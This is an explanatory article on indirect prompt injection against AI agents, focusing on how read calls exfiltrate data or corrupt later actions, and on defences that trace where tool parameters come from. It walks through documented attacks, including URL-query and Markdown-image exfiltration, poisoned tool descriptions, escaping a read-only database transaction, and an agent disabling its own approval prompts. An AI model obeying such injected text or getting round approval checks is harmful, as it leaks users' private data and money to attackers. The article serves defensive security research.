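# Prompt injection through read calls, and defences that trace where tool parameters come from

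## Agents, tool calls and injected instructions

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model will process, and the model may follow them as though they came from its user. The attack is most dangerous against agents, which are language models that carry out a task by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. Those tools may search a mailbox, open web pages, send money or delete files. Someone who can put text where an agent will read it can sometimes direct those tools without access to the user's accounts or computer.

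Agent designers tend to guard calls that send, pay or delete, but give little scrutiny to calls that only fetch information. Attackers can use those calls too, so some researchers have built defences that trace each value in a tool call to its source and compare that source with what the user authorized.

### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model, which only produces text, and ordinary software that does the rest. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two interact in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. The request names a tool and fills in its parameters, the tool's named inputs, such as a URL, a recipient or a file path. The software runs the tool,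 appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, by which point, Bolin notes, the agent may have made hundreds of tool calls.

Suppose a user asks an agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model first requests a shell command that prints the file. The software runs the command and adds the file's text to the prompt. The model needs that text before it can choose an edit, so the sequence of steps isn't set beforehand. In their survey of agent security, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) count this among the main differences between agents and traditional software, where programmers largely fix the order of steps in advance. An agent is useful because its next step depends on what it has just read, but this also means that a stranger's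 text can change what it does.

### One stream of text

In Codex, Bolin explains, every item in the initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight its content should get. But the model receives the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens (numbered fragments of text), and each tool's output joins the same sequence. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute prompt injection to the fact that language models work directly on text and have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. Roles and training make a model more likely to follow its user over a web page, but it can still act on a sentence in the page.

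Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping the command separate from the user's input, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models can't be protected in the same way. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can mark outside text as data, or train a model to prefer its user's instructions, but these measures only make a successful attack less likely. David C expects that prompt injection may never go away in the way that SQL injection largely has.

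Indirect prompt injection is the form of the attack that matters for agents. An attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads while doing someone else's task. David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. Kim and colleagues consider this the most constrained position for an attacker, but still a highly realistic one. They separately list attacks that plant false data without an instruction, such as a wrong value for a payment, though an attacker can easily combine the two.

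Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that an agent should not disregard every instruction it finds in outside content, because most are harmless and some are necessary. For example, an agent that ignores a checkout page's instruction to log in first will not complete the purchase. They add that the same sentence may deserve trust in a site's official interface but not in a user review. If they are right, and the checkout example is hard to dispute, a filter needs to use a text's source as well as its wording to determine whether the agent should act on it.

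### Read calls and write calls

A read call is a tool call whose declared purpose is to fetch information, such as opening a page, searching or reading a file. A write call is one whose declared purpose is to change or send something, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting a file. Kim and colleagues make much the same distinction between "retrieval tools" and "execution tools". A local read, such as a calendar lookup, stays within the user's own data. An outbound read sends a request outside the user's systems, where an outsider can see its contents.

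There is a decent argument that read calls are safe. A lookup leaves the user's files, money and messages unchanged, and an attacker who tricks an agent into reading something seems to need a further step to do harm. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) argues explicitly that a read prompted by an attacker is harmless by itself, because damage comes only when the agent goes on to write or send, and the audit still covers those later steps. Exempting reads also has a practical motive, since many of the false alarms in that study came from lookups. The paper classifies 69 tools from the AgentDojo test environment as 44 local reads, 24 writes or other outward actions, and one external read, the tool that opens a web page. Local reads skip the audit's checks, but the web page tool is still checked because its URL can carry data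 out.

Products and standards draw similar distinctions. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, its coding agent, Claude Code, can read and search files inside the working directory in Manual mode without asking, but needs the user's permission to edit a file or fetch a web page. Claude Code also runs a built-in set of read-only shell commands without asking, such as those that list a directory or print a file. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, let a tool's provider mark the tool as read-only, and they give skipping the confirmation dialog as an example of how an agent's software might use that mark. They warn that the mark is only a hint. A dishonest provider can label a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway.

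Some research systems apply the rule more bluntly. The gateway in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) allows reads and blocks every other call. For ordinary web traffic, it treats every GET request, the kind a browser sends to load a page, as a read. *AgentPrivArena* (2026), a test of how well agents protect private data, divides its tools into those that locate records, those that return their contents and those that transmit, and its stated premise is that only the transmitting tools can leak. That may well be true of the curated tools in that test, but it isn't true of read calls in general, because a request for a web page can carry data to whoever runs the page.

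*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) takes the less common position that low-risk reads and high-consequence writes both need an authorization decision.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this kind of problem a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

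Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. The operators had given the compiler permission to write there so that it could record statistics about its own use. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, and one user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to send its debugging output there. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records.

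Each permission in the story made sense, since users had good reasons to send output to files in other directories and the compiler had to write its statistics somewhere. Hardy rejects the obvious patches. A check for the name of the billing file would miss the other sensitive files in the directory, and a ban on SYSX would block people with legitimate access to it. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", its own permission and that of the user who invoked it, with no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are references that identify a file and also authorize their holder to write to it. A user would then have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and someone with no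 right to the billing records would not have a capability for them.

An agent is in a similar position to the compiler. It holds its user's authority over a mailbox or a bank account, and it takes in text from people who have no such authority. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent uses its user's authority to follow instructions in untrusted content. They point out that the agent needs permission to read a mailbox that strangers can write to. David C is more pessimistic and calls language models "inherently confusable". Engineers can repair a conventional deputy, but David C thinks they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack on a language model.

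One detail of the Tymshare case applies especially well to agents. The compiler made a kind of call it was allowed to make, writing to a file in its home directory. The problem was that a person without authority over the billing file had chosen the file name, a parameter of that call.

### A booking with two injected instructions

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) illustrates a defence named AuthGraph with an example that can also help explain the attacks and other defences. A user asks an agent to check the inbox for a conference invitation from a Dr. Chen, book a flight and a hotel for the trip, and put the itinerary in the calendar. If there is no attack, the agent makes seven tool calls.

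| Tool call | Kind | What the agent needs for it |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | Read | The sender's name, from the user's request |
| Read the email | Read | The message that the search found |
| Search flights | Read | The city and dates in the email: San Francisco, June 15–17 |
| Search hotels | Read | The same city and dates |
| Book the flight | Write | A flight code |
| Book the hotel | Write | A hotel |
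| Create the calendar event | Write | The itinerary |

The user does not supply a flight code, a hotel or even the destination. The agent has to get these from what it reads, so any defence that forbade this would also prevent the agent from doing its job.

Suppose an attacker has altered one of the hotel listings on an outside booking platform. The listing now includes what looks like a special offer from a partner airline, with instructions for the agent to use the flight code EVIL-123 and open a web page for verification. The flight search had returned two genuine options, FL-456 and FL-789. The attacker can change only the listing, not the user's request, the agent's standing instructions or the definitions of its tools. If the agent complies, it books the fraudulent flight and visits the attacker's page, while the user believes that everything went normally.

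The instruction about the flight code corrupts a write call. The agent was going to book a flight anyway, so it calls the expected tool at the expected point in the task. Only one parameter value is wrong, and it came from a hotel listing.

The instruction about the web page adds only a read call, which the task doesn't need. The call changes nothing in the user's mailbox, calendar or bank account, but it sends a request to a server the attacker chose.

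### Attack success rate and utility

Researchers score attacks and defences with two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and papers usually report it both with and without an attack. Each figure means little without the other, because an agent that refused every tool call would have an attack success rate of zero but could not book a flight.

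The definition of utility under attack varies slightly between papers. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task as solved only if the agent completes it without adversarial side effects, while Li and colleagues mention only completion of the user's original task in their definition. An agent that made the right bookings but also opened the attacker's page could therefore meet the second definition, as written, but not the first.

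Most of the published figures come from two test environments. One is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs. It simulates an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks in total. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases, so an attack success rate of 1% means about six successful attacks. AgentDojo uses code to check whether the agent and the attacker succeeded, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge.

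Li and colleagues built AgentDyn because they found AgentDojo's tasks too predictable, with only 6 of the 97 requiring the agent to revise its plan in light of what it finds. AgentDyn has 60 user tasks and 28 attacker goals across shopping, GitHub and daily life, which combine into 560 cases. Every user task involves replanning and at least one helpful instruction from a third party. Users often leave details open, and *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark, counts only 18 of the 60 requests as fully specified.

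An attack success rate also depends on the attack and on the model. In 2024 tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Both teams relied mainly on one generic attack, which presents the injected text as an important message that takes precedence over the user's request. Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained many newer models on this template, so they concentrate on somewhat older models such as GPT-4o. A low rate for a recent model may therefore reflect only training on this template.

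## How a read call can achieve an attacker's goal

In the booking example, the altered hotel listing sends the agent to the attacker's web page, and the agent writes the address it requests. If the attacker can get the agent to put private information in that address, the request delivers the information to the attacker.

A read call can help an attacker in three other ways. It can bring a secret into the agent's context, and the agent can then reveal that secret in another permitted call or in its answer. It can supply the record, address or link that a later action uses. And a tool that its provider labels read-only may still be able to change things. Attackers often combine these, for example by having an agent search a mailbox and then open a URL that contains what it found.

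### Requests that carry data out

A web address usually has a path after the domain name, and often a query, which is a series of named values that help determine what the site returns. The server receives both and commonly logs them, so whoever runs the server can read anything the sender put there.

To exploit this, an attacker needs the agent to have something worth stealing in its context, such as a client list from an earlier step or an API key (a password that one program uses to access another). The agent then reads the attacker's text, which contains an instruction to open a page on the attacker's server and add the secret to the address. When the agent requests that address, the attacker finds the secret in the server's log. This works even if the server returns an error page. A search query can carry data in the same way if the attacker runs the search service or can see its logs.

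One request can hold a fair amount. Developers commonly keep web addresses under about 2,000 characters, although many servers accept longer ones. Software can encode any data using 64 characters that are safe in an address: the upper-case and lower-case letters, the ten digits and two punctuation marks. Because 64 is 2 to the power of 6, each character carries 6 bits:

2,000 characters × 6 bits = 12,000 bits = 1,500 bytes

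The domain name uses a little of this capacity. A model that copies English text into the address can fit about the same amount. An average word is roughly five letters and a space, and a space usually takes three characters in an address, so each word takes up about eight characters and 2,000 characters hold about 250 words. That is enough for a password, an API key or a short email. A 100-kilobyte file would take 67 requests, which could be possible for an agent that can make hundreds of tool calls.

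In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) lists three features that together leave an agent open to this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate externally. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into finding private data and sending it out.

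Outbound reads supply the third element, a way to send data out. Willison counts any tool that can make an HTTP request, the kind that fetches a web page, even if the tool only loads an image. For example, an assistant might be able to search a mailbox and open web pages but not send email. The mailbox holds private messages and text from strangers, and the page tool can send data out. Someone who looked only for tools that send or post would wrongly conclude that the third element was missing.

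Willison lists 17 reports of such attacks on production systems between April 2023 and June 2025, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the channel through which stolen data could be sent out. Users who assemble an agent from separately made tools have no vendor to do this for them, so Willison advises them never to combine the three elements.

### Jules, Notion and Rovo

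Jules, a coding agent from Google, normally proposes a plan and waits for approval before it hands the work to other agents with more powerful tools. *Google Jules*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack from May 2025 that finished before Jules had proposed a plan. The attacker put instructions in a GitHub issue, a report that people can file about a software project. When Jules read the issue, it opened a source code file on its machine and sent the whole file to the attacker's server with view_text_website, a tool for extracting the text of web pages. The planning agent already had both of the tools the attack required.

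Embrace The Red calls the approval step good design, and it may well have stopped an attack on the later agents. But Jules could already read files and open any web page while preparing the plan. The post recommends a list of permitted domains, or a plan that names every outside address before Jules connects to it. Google received the report on May 21, 2025. Jules later left beta with the weaknesses only partly fixed, as far as Embrace The Red could tell, and Google had not given a current status when the post appeared.

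The attack on Notion 3.0 in September 2025 used a search tool. Notion makes software for shared notes and databases, and version 3.0 added agents that can work through them unaided. The security company CodeIntegrity built a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report but also contained white text on a white background. The user only had to upload the PDF and ask for a summary. The hidden text directed the agent to read a file of clients, join the company names and their annual revenue figures into one string, and add the string to an address falsely described as an internal system. The agent then opened the address with its web search tool. Willison, in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*, credits the attack to Abi Raghuram.

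Notion responded within days, according to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025). It improved its detection of injected text, gave administrators a way to turn off web access, and began asking users to approve any suspicious or model-generated link before an agent opens it. The approval rule seems the most useful, because it applies to a link the model wrote even if the detector missed the text that prompted it. Notion says its layered safeguards make a successful attack less likely, and it still advises caution with unfamiliar files and links.

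Turning off an agent's web search doesn't stop it from sending data to an attacker if it can still open URLs. Rovo is Atlassian's agent for working across its products, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores documents. In *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, the security company PromptArmor describes a 2026 attack in which a user uploads a guide containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, adds what it finds to the attacker's URL, and opens that URL with its URL retrieval tool. PromptArmor found that this worked even in organisations that had disabled web search for Rovo, because the setting didn't disable the URL retrieval tool, which Rovo uses to open search results. A user who returned to the chat later would see sensible suggestions for the tickets and no sign of the attack.

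PromptArmor reported the vulnerability to Atlassian on May 23. Atlassian assigned a case number, then sent nothing further for more than two months despite several reminders. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a similar finding, in which instructions in a programming blog made Google's code editor, Antigravity, send out credentials and code through a browser agent. Google's response was also limited, relying on a disclaimer that warned users about such risks.

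### The Silent Egress experiment

Researchers staged all of these attacks themselves, and one success doesn't show how often an attack would work. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured the success rate in a controlled setting. They studied assistants that automatically preview any web address a user mentions, because the preview puts the page's title, description and text in the model's context, including parts the user never sees.

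The eBay team ran Qwen2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, on their own machines. Each run began with the same request to summarise a page. The model's context already contained a secret, and the page contained an instruction to send the secret to a server that the researchers controlled. They varied where on the page the instruction appeared (title, description, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction asked for the secret in one request or in four fragments. They ran each of the 16 resulting configurations 30 times.

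The agent contacted the collection server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). In 120 runs with harmless pages, it never did. Where the instruction was placed made little difference when the secret was sent in one piece. Attacks succeeded 100% of the time with the instruction in the link text, title or body, and 96.7% of the time with it in the description. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless, so a safety check of the answer alone would have missed nearly all of them.

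Splitting the secret across requests made the attack less reliable but harder to notice. Averaged over the published configurations, about 99% of single-request runs reached the server, compared with 77% of split runs. The first request contained recognisable secret material in 96.7% of single-request runs but only 26.3% of split runs. Lan and colleagues also report a rate of 15.8% for the first three requests of split runs together. That figure must be wrong, because by their definition the first three requests include the first, so the rate can't be lower than 26.3%.

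They also tried defences against the simplest version of the attack, again with 30 runs each.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send the secret | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt forbidding the agent to obey web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both the prompt and the tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
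| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The result for permitted domains is the most convincing, because the agent tried to send the secret every time and the software blocked every attempt. The address filter is less impressive than its score, since one of the words it blocked was "collect", which also appeared in the address of the researchers' collection server. An attacker would choose another word. It's also hard to explain why the last two filters reduced the number of attempts, since Lan and colleagues describe both as checking an address after the model has written it. They suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when monitoring is active, but it is unclear how the model would detect the monitoring.

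The overall rate of 88.1% is not an estimate for commercial products. Lan and colleagues placed the secret directly in the context, gave the model almost no standing instructions, and tested only one small model. They argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions and use tools more reliably, but did not test any. The experiment is still good evidence that an agent can leak a secret through a page request and give its user an ordinary summary.

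### Coding agents that fetch pages without asking

An agent can ask its user before it opens a page. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) checked whether eight widely used coding agents do this. They intercepted traffic between each agent and its model and, where possible, read or reverse-engineered the agent's code. The paper labels the agents A1 to A8 because the researchers were still reporting flaws to the vendors.

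Four of the eight, A1, A4, A5 and A7, had a built-in tool for fetching web pages. Only A4 fetched pages without the user's approval. Its context already contained details of the user's system and the contents of any open files, so an attacker could steal these without making A4 read anything else. A4 also read files outside the project folder without asking, so a malicious web page could direct it to open, say, a private key elsewhere on the computer and send the key out in a page request.

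A1 always asked for the user's approval before using its own fetch tool, but third-party extensions controlled whether their tools needed approval. Lee and colleagues found that seven of the ten most-installed extensions that offered tools to agents didn't ask for approval, including a web search extension from Microsoft. If A1's user refused a page request, an attacker might still be able to send the same data in a search query.

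Lee and colleagues reported A4's missing approval request and 14 other issues across the eight agents to the vendors. Vendors dismissed some further reports as intended behaviour, largely because their security rules did not cover attacks that begin with a user action, such as searching the web or copying a project. That is a weak reason to exclude these attacks, since coding agents exist to do such things. But a request for approval only helps if the user can tell a bad address from a good one. Lan and colleagues doubt that most users could judge whether a request described as a connectivity check was legitimate.

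### Secrets that a read brings into the context

A local read adds text to the agent's context without sending anything to an outsider, but the model can repeat that text in anything it writes afterwards. An attacker can therefore have the agent read a private file with one call and disclose it with a second call that the user has good reason to allow.

Invariant Labs demonstrated this in 2025 with a calculator. The tool took two numbers to add and a third parameter for a side note. Its description contained hidden instructions to read a configuration file and an SSH key file (SSH keys give access to remote computers) and put their contents in the side note, on the grounds that the tool would not work otherwise. The description was part of the agent's prompt, so when a user of the code editor Cursor asked for a simple sum, the agent read the files and passed their contents to the calculator.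 Cursor displayed a harmless-looking addition and did not show the tool's description. The provider of such a tool receives its parameters and can add the instructions weeks after people have begun to trust the tool.

The call that discloses data can also be one that the task requires. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, describes an attack on users of Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects. The attacker opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, and hides instructions for an agent that helps review it. The agent works with the reviewer's permissions, which may cover projects the attacker can't see. It reads wiki pages from one of those projects and posts their contents to the attacker's pull request.

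Each call in that attack looks reasonable on its own. The reviewer is entitled to read the wiki, and a reviewing agent is supposed to post on pull requests. The problem is that the agent passed information from a project the attacker couldn't see to a place where the attacker could read it. Underhill reports that Microsoft triaged the finding in July 2026 and that protection against such injections was applied unevenly.

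An attacker can sometimes get data out through the agent's answer. Many chat programs display Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, which can include an image by giving its web address. The user's browser requests the image automatically, so if the agent has put a secret in the address, the browser sends the secret to the image's server without any further tool call by the agent. To prevent this, developers can set a content security policy, which limits the sites from which a page may load images and other material.

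Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, had such a policy, but it allowed Google's domain for documents. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* shows how an attacker could use this exception. Google hosts its online forms on the same domain, and a form's owner can create an address that, when opened, submits the form with answers already filled in. PromptArmor hid instructions in an email and asked the assistant to summarise the mail from the last hour. The assistant found the messages, copied their contents into the address of an attacker's form, and presented the address as an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form, and the attacker could read the emails in the form's responses. The user did not have to open the malicious email.

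The browser submitted the form with an ordinary GET request. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, says the root cause was the policy's exception for a Google domain whose forms save data sent by GET. This is a serious problem for lists of permitted domains in general. Google could be trusted not to attack Superhuman's users, but it stored data for anyone who made a form.

PromptArmor extracted the full contents of several emails in one answer, and parts of more than 40 in another test. If a single 2,000-character address had carried all 40, each email would have had about 37 bytes, roughly enough for a subject line. The assistant could also fetch any web address to answer questions about current events. An attacker could therefore leak email text more directly, without the form, by having the assistant open an address with the text in its query.

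PromptArmor reported the flaw to Superhuman on the night of Friday, December 5, 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday, released its first permanent fix a day later, and released more fixes in December and January. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* describes the same route in OpenAI's Codex. When asked to sort through emails, Codex submitted them to an attacker's Google Form, again by way of an image. PromptArmor disclosed the flaw in April 2026, and OpenAI fixed it.

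The image can also be part of a diagram. Lee and colleagues tested this on the agent they call A2, which could read files outside the project folder without approval. Following instructions they had placed in a Git issue, A2 read an API key from a settings file and drew a diagram in its answer. The diagram included an image whose address contained the key, so displaying it sent the key to the attacker's server, even though A2 had no tool for fetching web pages. The vendor already knew about the flaw from another report and had patched it.

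### Lookups that choose what a later action uses

An attacker may want to corrupt the user's task rather than obtain information. In the booking example, the false flight code corrupts a booking that the user asked for, but sends the attacker nothing secret.

Payments are open to the same attack. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice, and the agent searches the mailbox for the supplier's bank details. An attacker has sent an email with a different account number. If the agent uses that number, the user may see a payment to the right supplier for the right amount, with only the account wrong. Even without an instruction, a plausible false statement that the supplier has changed banks could mislead the agent, as it sometimes misleads human clerks.

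The value an attacker wants the agent to use may also be genuine. A listing could persuade the agent to choose flight FL-789 over FL-456, although both codes came from the real flight search. A link can work in the same way. If the agent looks up a hotel's website and adds the link to a calendar event, the user, rather than the agent, may take the final step days later by opening it and reaching a false login page.

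Lee and colleagues demonstrated a more damaging version on A1. The user's agent fetches a web page containing the attacker's text, which supplies the contents of two later calls. The first call turns off A1's approval requests by writing a settings file in the project folder, where A1 did not ask before writing files. The second runs a command of the attacker's choice, which A1 would normally have asked about. The user had approved the page request, but had no reason to think this would let the agent run commands. Someone else had already reported the settings flaw to the vendor.

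In another Invariant Labs experiment, a malicious calculator tool changed the recipient of an email. Its description falsely claimed that all messages had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. The agent used that address in a separate, legitimate email tool, even though the user had named a different recipient. The text came from a list of tools rather than a lookup, but it affected the email in the same way a poisoned contact record would.

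The lethal trifecta is less useful for recognising these attacks, because Willison designed it to explain the theft of private data. A booking agent with no access to private files could still buy the wrong ticket. Likewise, in the booking example, blocking outbound reads to unknown sites would have stopped the request to the attacker's page but not the fraudulent booking.

### Read-only tools that change something

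A "read-only" label offers little protection if the underlying system can still make changes. In the Superhuman attack, for example, the browser requested an image, and the request created a new response to a Google form. By convention, a GET request should only retrieve something, but a server's developers can make it do anything. Many websites confirm an email address when someone opens a link. Software that lets every GET request through as a read would allow all such changes.

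TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes a more serious failure in a tool for querying PostgreSQL, a widely used database system. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, tested a version from Docker Hub, an online library of ready-to-run software. That version was based on a reference implementation from Anthropic and had more than 100,000 downloads. It was presented as letting a model inspect a database but never modify it.

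The tool tried to enforce this by opening a read-only transaction, a group of commands in which the database refuses changes, and running the agent's query inside it. But the tool sent the query to PostgreSQL as a single piece of text, which PostgreSQL allows to contain several commands. A query could begin by ending the read-only transaction and starting another without the restriction. Any commands after that could alter the database.

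TrendAI built a simulated company to show what an attacker could do with this. An agent handled customer support tickets from a database that also held authentication tokens, which allow their holder to use an account without a password. Customers could see the comments on their tickets but not the tokens. The attacker filed a ticket that resembled an internal procedure, and the agent followed it by making two calls to the same supposedly read-only tool. It used one call to read the table of tokens and the other to escape the read-only restriction and copy the tokens into a comment on the ticket. The attacker then opened the ticket and read them.

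The tool's developers apparently meant it to be read-only but made a mistake in enforcing this, so the attack did not require anyone to lie about the tool. A more reliable approach is to give the tool a database account without write permission, so that PostgreSQL rejects the change however the query is worded. The agent could still have read the tokens and leaked them through another tool or in its answer.

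The developers deprecated the original tool in July 2025, and the software company Datadog publicly described the vulnerability the following month, but the Docker version remained available into 2026. TrendAI reported the flaw to Docker on January 28, 2026. Docker confirmed it two days later and then removed the tool from its library.

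## Why authorizing only write calls leaves a gap

The software that runs an agent can check each tool call before carrying it out. Under write-side authorization, it checks only calls that change or send something, and runs lookups without checking them. This limits the damage an injection can do without interfering with ordinary work, but it relies on assumptions that several of the attacks above violate.

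### How write-side authorization works

A developer first sorts the agent's tools by their declared effect. *ToolRegistry* (2025) describes a library that has tags for this, such as read-only, destructive and network. Its ready-made rules allow read-only tools and ask the user about destructive or network tools. A tool that opens web pages could reasonably be tagged both read-only and network, so the developer has to decide which rule takes priority. *Agentao* (2026) describes similar software with several permission modes. Its read-only mode allows reading and searching and denies any tool without a read-only flag.

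The software can judge a write call by comparing it with a plan made before the agent read any outside text, applying a fixed policy, or asking a person. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, requires this check only for actions that the software can't undo, such as sending an email, and lets the operator choose whether a written policy or a person decides. Surapani and colleagues suggest allowing low-risk reads with narrow credentials and a log entry, but asking the user to approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

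Read calls are checked less strictly largely because there are so many of them. Metere argues that people who must approve every irreversible action soon start approving without looking, and reads would add many more requests. Agents also often need a read that nobody foresaw, which a strict automatic check will block.

### What the read exemption saves

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, by Doron Shavit, measures this drawback. Before the agent reads anything, a language model turns the user's request and the list of available tools into a plan. The plan lists the tools the task should need, any parameter values the request determines, and any required order of steps. Ordinary code then checks each call against the plan in a few millionths of a second.

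In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who else is invited to a networking event. The event's description contains an instruction to email an attacker. The plan includes only calendar and contact lookups, so the audit blocks the email.

Shavit replayed logged runs of GPT-4o and recorded which calls the audit would have stopped. On 76 test tasks, the full audit cut the attack success rate from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it flagged at least one call in 40% of the tasks when there was no attack. In one round of tests, it flagged 73 legitimate calls, including 32 local reads, mostly ones that listed or read chat channels, and 12 requests for web pages.

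Shavit therefore exempted local reads and kept checking write tools and get_webpage, the one outbound read. The table gives two attack success rates. The first counts an attack as stopped if the audit flags its first malicious call. The second counts it as stopped if the audit flags the first malicious call that isn't a local read, which Shavit calls the harmful step.

| Policy | Attack success, first malicious call | Attack success, harmful step | Legitimate calls flagged | Legitimate tasks blocked |
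|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.7% | 45.7% | – | – |
| Full audit | 3.3% | 2.0% | 25.0% | 31.1% |
| Full audit, local reads exempt | 11.4% | 2.0% | 13.9% | 23.2% |
| Full audit, local reads and get_webpage exempt | 14.9% | 5.8% | 8.6% | 17.5% |
| Audit without ordering rules, local reads exempt | 13.4% | 4.3% | 9.7% | 8.8% |

The exemption worsens the first rate because many attacks begin with a lookup, such as an email search, that the audit no longer stops. The rate at the harmful step stays at 2.0%, and the audit blocks noticeably fewer legitimate tasks. Shavit prefers the version in the last row, which also drops the rules about the order of steps.

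The unchanged 2.0% is weaker evidence than it looks. The measure excludes malicious local reads by definition, so exempting them could raise it only indirectly, for example by enabling a later step in the plan. The result shows that this didn't happen, but it can't show that the reads were harmless. Shavit introduced the measure after seeing how the exemption affected the first one, and acknowledges that an attack leaking data through reads alone would evade the audit.

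Exempting get_webpage alone nearly triples attack success at the harmful step. This is a good reason to keep checking outbound reads, even though they cause many false alarms.

All of these figures come from replays of an older model and depend on the assumption that an agent gives up when the audit stops a call. Shavit also tried 20 live runs with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The model never followed the injected instruction, so there was nothing for the audit to prevent.

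### When an injected read is harmless

Shavit's argument that a malicious read call is harmless by itself holds only if the developer has classified the tools correctly, the software checks every route out of the system, and the check on a write can detect when a read has corrupted that write.

The PostgreSQL tool that TrendAI tested breaks the first condition, because its read-only label was wrong. A developer can also misclassify a tool without any bug or dishonesty. Shavit counts lookups of travel data as local reads, which is reasonable in AgentDojo, where the travel agency is simulated. But a real hotel search would send the city and dates to an outside company. Shavit notes that the classification applies only to a particular set of tools, so a developer who copied it into a real booking agent would make a mistake.

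The attack on Rovo breaks the second condition, because turning off web search left the URL retrieval tool available. An agent can also leak data through its final answer, as the image in the Superhuman attack showed. This route is easy to forget because it isn't a tool call. Shavit's audit checks only tool calls, so it wouldn't block an agent from leaking a file this way after an exempt local read.

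EchoLeak, an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, also leaked data through the address of an image in the agent's answer. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, uses this case to distinguish failures of integrity from failures of confidentiality. Dongol compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in outside content. The agent has integrity if every series of actions an attacker can make it take is one the reference agent could also take, given some outside content. Copilot would have put an image of that kind in its answer anyway, so by Dongol's definition EchoLeak preserves integrity but breaches confidentiality. A check that looks only for unexpected actions would miss it.

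The third condition fails when a lookup supplies a bad value to a write that the user wanted. If an agent finds a false account number in the mailbox, the plan still includes the payment call. Shavit instructs the planning model to constrain a parameter only when the request settles its value, and to leave open any value that the agent will look up. This is necessary because the plan can't contain a flight code that the agent hasn't found yet. But as a result, 61% of the steps in the plans leave parameters unconstrained, and a plan for the trip to San Francisco would probably accept any flight code.

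The audit also has a check that tracks suspicious values, but it wouldn't help because it only looks for text from calls that have already failed another check, and an exempt read never fails one. The reasoning model that Shavit uses to reconsider flagged calls wouldn't help either, because it receives only those calls. Shavit withholds tool results from the model so that injected text can't influence it, but this also prevents it from verifying where a parameter value came from.

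### Security goals that cover only side effects

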